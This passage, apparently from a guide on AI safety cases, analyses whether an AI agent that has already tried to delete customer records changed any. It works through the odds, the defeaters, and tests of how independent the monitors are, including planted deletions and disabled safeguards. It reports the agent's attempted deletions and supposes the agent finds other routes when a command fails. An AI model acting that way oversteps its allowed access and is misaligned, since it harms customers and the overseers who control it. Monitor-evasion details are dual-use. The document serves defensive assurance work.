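| Odds that no record changed | 9 to 1 before the two reports, and no more than 900 to 1 after them |
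| What would defeat the claim | An unexplained difference from the previous evening's backup, a gap in the log, or a customer table that the log doesn't cover |
| Outside the claim | Whether the agent copied records, and how it will behave on other nights |

The planted writes support a joint miss rate below about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, so the staff cannot justify a ratio above 100. A 1 per cent chance that one fault had stopped both checks from flagging anything would also limit the ratio to 100, however well the checks did in the tests.

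The starting odds are lower than the staff's usual 99 to 1 because the agent has already tried to delete records, which is the most worrying fact about the night. The entry assumes that an agent whose command fails finds another way to make the change 1 time in 10.

The row on what would defeat the claim lists three kinds of *defeater*, Barrett and colleagues' term for a reason to doubt part of a safety case. A missing record in the backup comparison would be direct evidence that the claim is false. A gap in the log would make the evidence less reliable. A table that the log doesn't cover would invalidate the inference from "no write in the log" to "no record changed", even if every entry were accurate.

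In Assurance 2.0, a claim stays unsupported until somebody has resolved its defeaters, and so does every claim that depends on it. Barrett and colleagues suggest starting with defeaters that are likely to be true, are easy to investigate, or could force large changes to the argument. The company should probably start with the backup comparison, which takes little effort and bears directly on whether a record changed.

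### Checks that provide evidence of independence

The entry's list of shared components gives reasons to suspect dependence, but doesn't show how much those components matter. The company can find out more with three checks.

The company can disable the safeguards one at a time in a test copy of the database. Staff would first disable the credential's checks by giving the agent's account write access, then plant deletions that succeed. Suppose the judge flags 29 of 30 deletions when the database refuses them, but only 21 of 30 when they go through. Much of its apparent accuracy then came from the credential's error messages, and it misses about 30 per cent of completed deletions. Staff would next restore the credential and switch off the judge, then restore the judge and switch off the log. If logging stops when they disable the credential's checks, the credential and the log share a component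 that the company had overlooked.

Removing protections from a test copy one at a time also lets staff test each safeguard separately. They need to confirm that the copy has no connection to the live records before they remove a protection from it.

Planted harmful actions give better evidence if the company plants a batch for each shared cause in the entry, because actions chosen at random might not test any of those causes. One batch could write to tables missing from the policy text, another could put the deletion at the end of a command too long for the shared program to process, and a third could use the administrator account. Someone who didn't help tune the safeguards should write the actions, using a fresh list of customer tables. Otherwise, the tests could share the safeguards' false assumptions.

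The staff should record which safeguards miss each action. If the judge and the log search each miss 30 of 300 actions, both would miss about 3 of the same actions if their misses were unrelated, and all 30 if their misses were identical. If both miss 12 of the same actions, the joint miss rate is about 4 per cent, so the likelihood ratio for two clear reports is at most about 25. The odds in the entry would then be at most 225 to 1.

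The company can also give the log to a reader outside the team that operates the agent. The reader should receive the raw entries, without the dashboard or the judge's report, and should work out from the database itself which tables contain customer data. It would help not to tell the reader that the agent has read-only access, because that belief could affect how they interpret a suspicious write. If staff plant some writes in the log, they can measure how often the reader and the operating team miss the same ones.

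Barrett and colleagues recommend that staff who didn't build the safety case challenge it, and that people outside the organisation then review it. They cite an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. One person involved said the reviewers found the risk partly because they had no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

Even an outside reader can't find a write that the software never recorded, so the company needs the backup comparison as well.
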